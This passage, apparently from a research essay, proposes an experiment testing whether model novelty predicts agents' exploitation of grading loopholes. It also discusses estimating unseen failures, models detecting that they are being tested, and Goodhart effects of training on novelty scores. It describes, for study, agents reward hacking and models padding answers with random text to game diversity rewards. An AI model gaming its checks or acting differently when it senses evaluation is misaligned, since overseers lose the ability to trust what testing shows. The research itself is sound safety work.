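2. They score every model in chat and in games, with the same number of answers to each prompt. They record its capability, training method, release date and exploit rate on known loopholes.
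3. One team builds tasks for agents. Each has an obvious route to a high score, a better legitimate route and at least one gap in the grading, and the instructions mention none of them. A second team sees the tasks but not the hidden routes, and writes down every strategy it expects.
4. The agents work on the tasks with equal tools, time and numbers of attempts.
5. Judges read every strategy that is missing from the second team's list, without knowing which model produced it or how novel its chats were. They label it as a discovery, an exploit, or a genuine solution that broke an unwritten limit, as the fusion agent's did.
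6. The researchers fit one regression for discoveries and another for exploits. They then freeze both, forecast the results for models that don't exist yet, and check the forecasts when those models come out.

Surprise is judged against the second team's list, which is fixed in advance so that hindsight can't change what counts. The hidden routes ensure there is something to find, and the team that built them can vary how hard they are to find, as *Hack-Verifiable Environments* did with its loopholes. But the most informative results would be strategies neither team had thought of. Judges would need the agents' actions and code more than their written reports, since a recognisable writing style could reveal the model.

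Publishing the criteria first prevents researchers from changing them later. Zhu set a threshold of 15 percentage points for one hypothesis, got 14.9, and reported that the hypothesis had failed, although it would have passed under two other reasonable versions of the analysis.

A test should also compare the forecasts with a simple baseline, such as the assumption that nothing changes from the previous model. Williams and colleagues fixed their predictions for the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 before they looked at data from real use. Their simulation was more accurate than this baseline for 11 of the 20 kinds, but no better overall. Rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 for a different set of 11 kinds, and the simulation was more accurate for 8 of those. A novelty score should likewise be most useful when a new model differs from the last one, so a test on a series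 of similar models could underestimate its value.

### The number of runs limits what anyone can find

Each extra attempt gives an agent another chance to do something new, so the number of strategies recorded depends partly on how long the researchers kept looking. Jung and Na (2026), in *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries*, had 32 AI judges with different invented personalities talk to chatbots, score them and list problems. The average score soon settled, while the number of distinct problems kept growing in proportion to the number of judges raised to the power 0.69. Eight judges produced scores 82 percent as reliable as those from all 32, but found only 42 percent of the problems.

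At that rate, doubling the number of judges uncovers about 61 percent more problems. If agents' strategies accumulate in the same way, doubling a model's attempts would by itself make the model look about 61 percent more inventive. A novelty score could also be stable while most of the model's unusual strategies remain unseen.

A rule that I. J. Good published in 1953 estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. That chance is roughly the share of observations so far whose kind has appeared exactly once. If 1,000 runs include 40 strategies that each occurred once, the next run has about a 4 percent chance of showing a new strategy.

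*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea for developers who want to check their results after every run and stop when the risk is low enough. It treats testing as a series of bets that the next run will contain no new kind of failure. An imaginary gambler who makes these bets loses money while new failures are common and wins money once they are rare, so large winnings are evidence that testing can stop. The guarantee holds however often the developer checks.

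Researchers tested the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 types. The chance that a session would contain a new type of failure started at about 15 percent. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to establish with 95 percent confidence that this chance had fallen below 10 percent. Letting an AI label most sessions cut the number of carefully checked labels needed to 896 but raised the number of sessions needed to 8,943.

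A 10% chance of meeting an unfamiliar failure is still high, and the method counts a misnamed file the same as a deleted database. Li, Hays and colleagues acknowledge that no amount of sampling can put an upper bound on the expected harm if an extremely rare failure can do unlimited damage. Extreme-value forecasting can't provide such a bound either, because it only works for behaviours that someone has already defined.

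### Models that recognise the test

An agent may also behave differently because it can tell that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of tests and of real use. The models ranked a test as more test-like than a real session 76 to 89 percent of the time, and the newest model in each closed family did best. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to make the same distinction, it classified at least 98.9 percent of the runs from each kind of standard test as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations.

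Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, treats the two as separate questions. But if inventive models are also better at spotting tests, and exploit less when they spot one, the proposed experiment could produce a $b_4$ of zero or below even though novelty predicts exploits in real work. The estimate could also be too high, because a model may exploit loopholes more freely when it recognises that a task has no real consequences.

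More realistic tasks would reduce the problem. In Williams and colleagues' simulated conversations, models recognised a test about as rarely as in real use. Agents are harder to test realistically because their tools depend on files and services that have since changed. The researchers therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses, with access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time and a database of past responses. A GPT-5.4 judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Without those aids, the judge made that mistake 11.6 percent of the time.

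Outsiders don't have such records for agents, but they could at least take the chat prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, instead of asking models for uses of a brick. They could also ask each model afterwards which tasks looked like tests and add its answers to the regression.

### When developers train on the score

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Developers already train models to give more varied answers, and the models can learn to raise their diversity scores without making their answers usefully different. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model rewarded for correct final answers and for diversity learned to answer correctly and then add random text. Using a language model to judge creativity has a similar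 weakness. *CreativeGame* (2026), a paper on computer-generated games, warns that training on such judgements leads to games that "sound creative" but have no new rules of play.

A common remedy is to reward novelty only in answers that are good enough. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a method that does this by comparing each answer with the original model's answers to the same prompt. The method raised one diversity score by 265 percent on prompts the model had not trained on. When the researchers asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the model named 40 different shades, more than twice as many as before. The model varies its answers this way only when its instructions assign it a numbered role, such as "You are role 3". Otherwise, it gives its usual answers. The same model could therefore score high or low on novelty depending on one line of its instructions.

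Rewarding novelty could make agents more likely to use exploits. *ExTra* (2026) gives a novelty bonus only to solutions that earn a reward for correctness, so unusual failures get no bonus. But if the correctness check has a loophole, a solution that exploits it would also pass, and a new exploit would earn more than a familiar legitimate solution.

How far a novelty score deteriorates depends on its errors. Suppose the score is the sum of true inventiveness and an error, such as credit for random text. If very large errors are rarer than very large differences in inventiveness, the highest scores still go mostly to inventive models. If large errors are more common, the highest scores go mostly to models that have learned to produce the error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how, as such errors become more extreme, the correlation between high scores and the true goal falls to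 zero and then turns negative, so that further training moves models away from the goal.

Developers who used the score as an alarm would have a reason to train models to score lower. A model trained to give conventional answers in chat would stop setting off the alarm but could still exploit loopholes when working as an agent. Keeping the test prompts secret would not be enough to prevent this, since the training in *Forty Shades of Blue* carried over to prompts the model had never seen. Researchers would have to check in each new generation of models whether the score still predicts what agents do.
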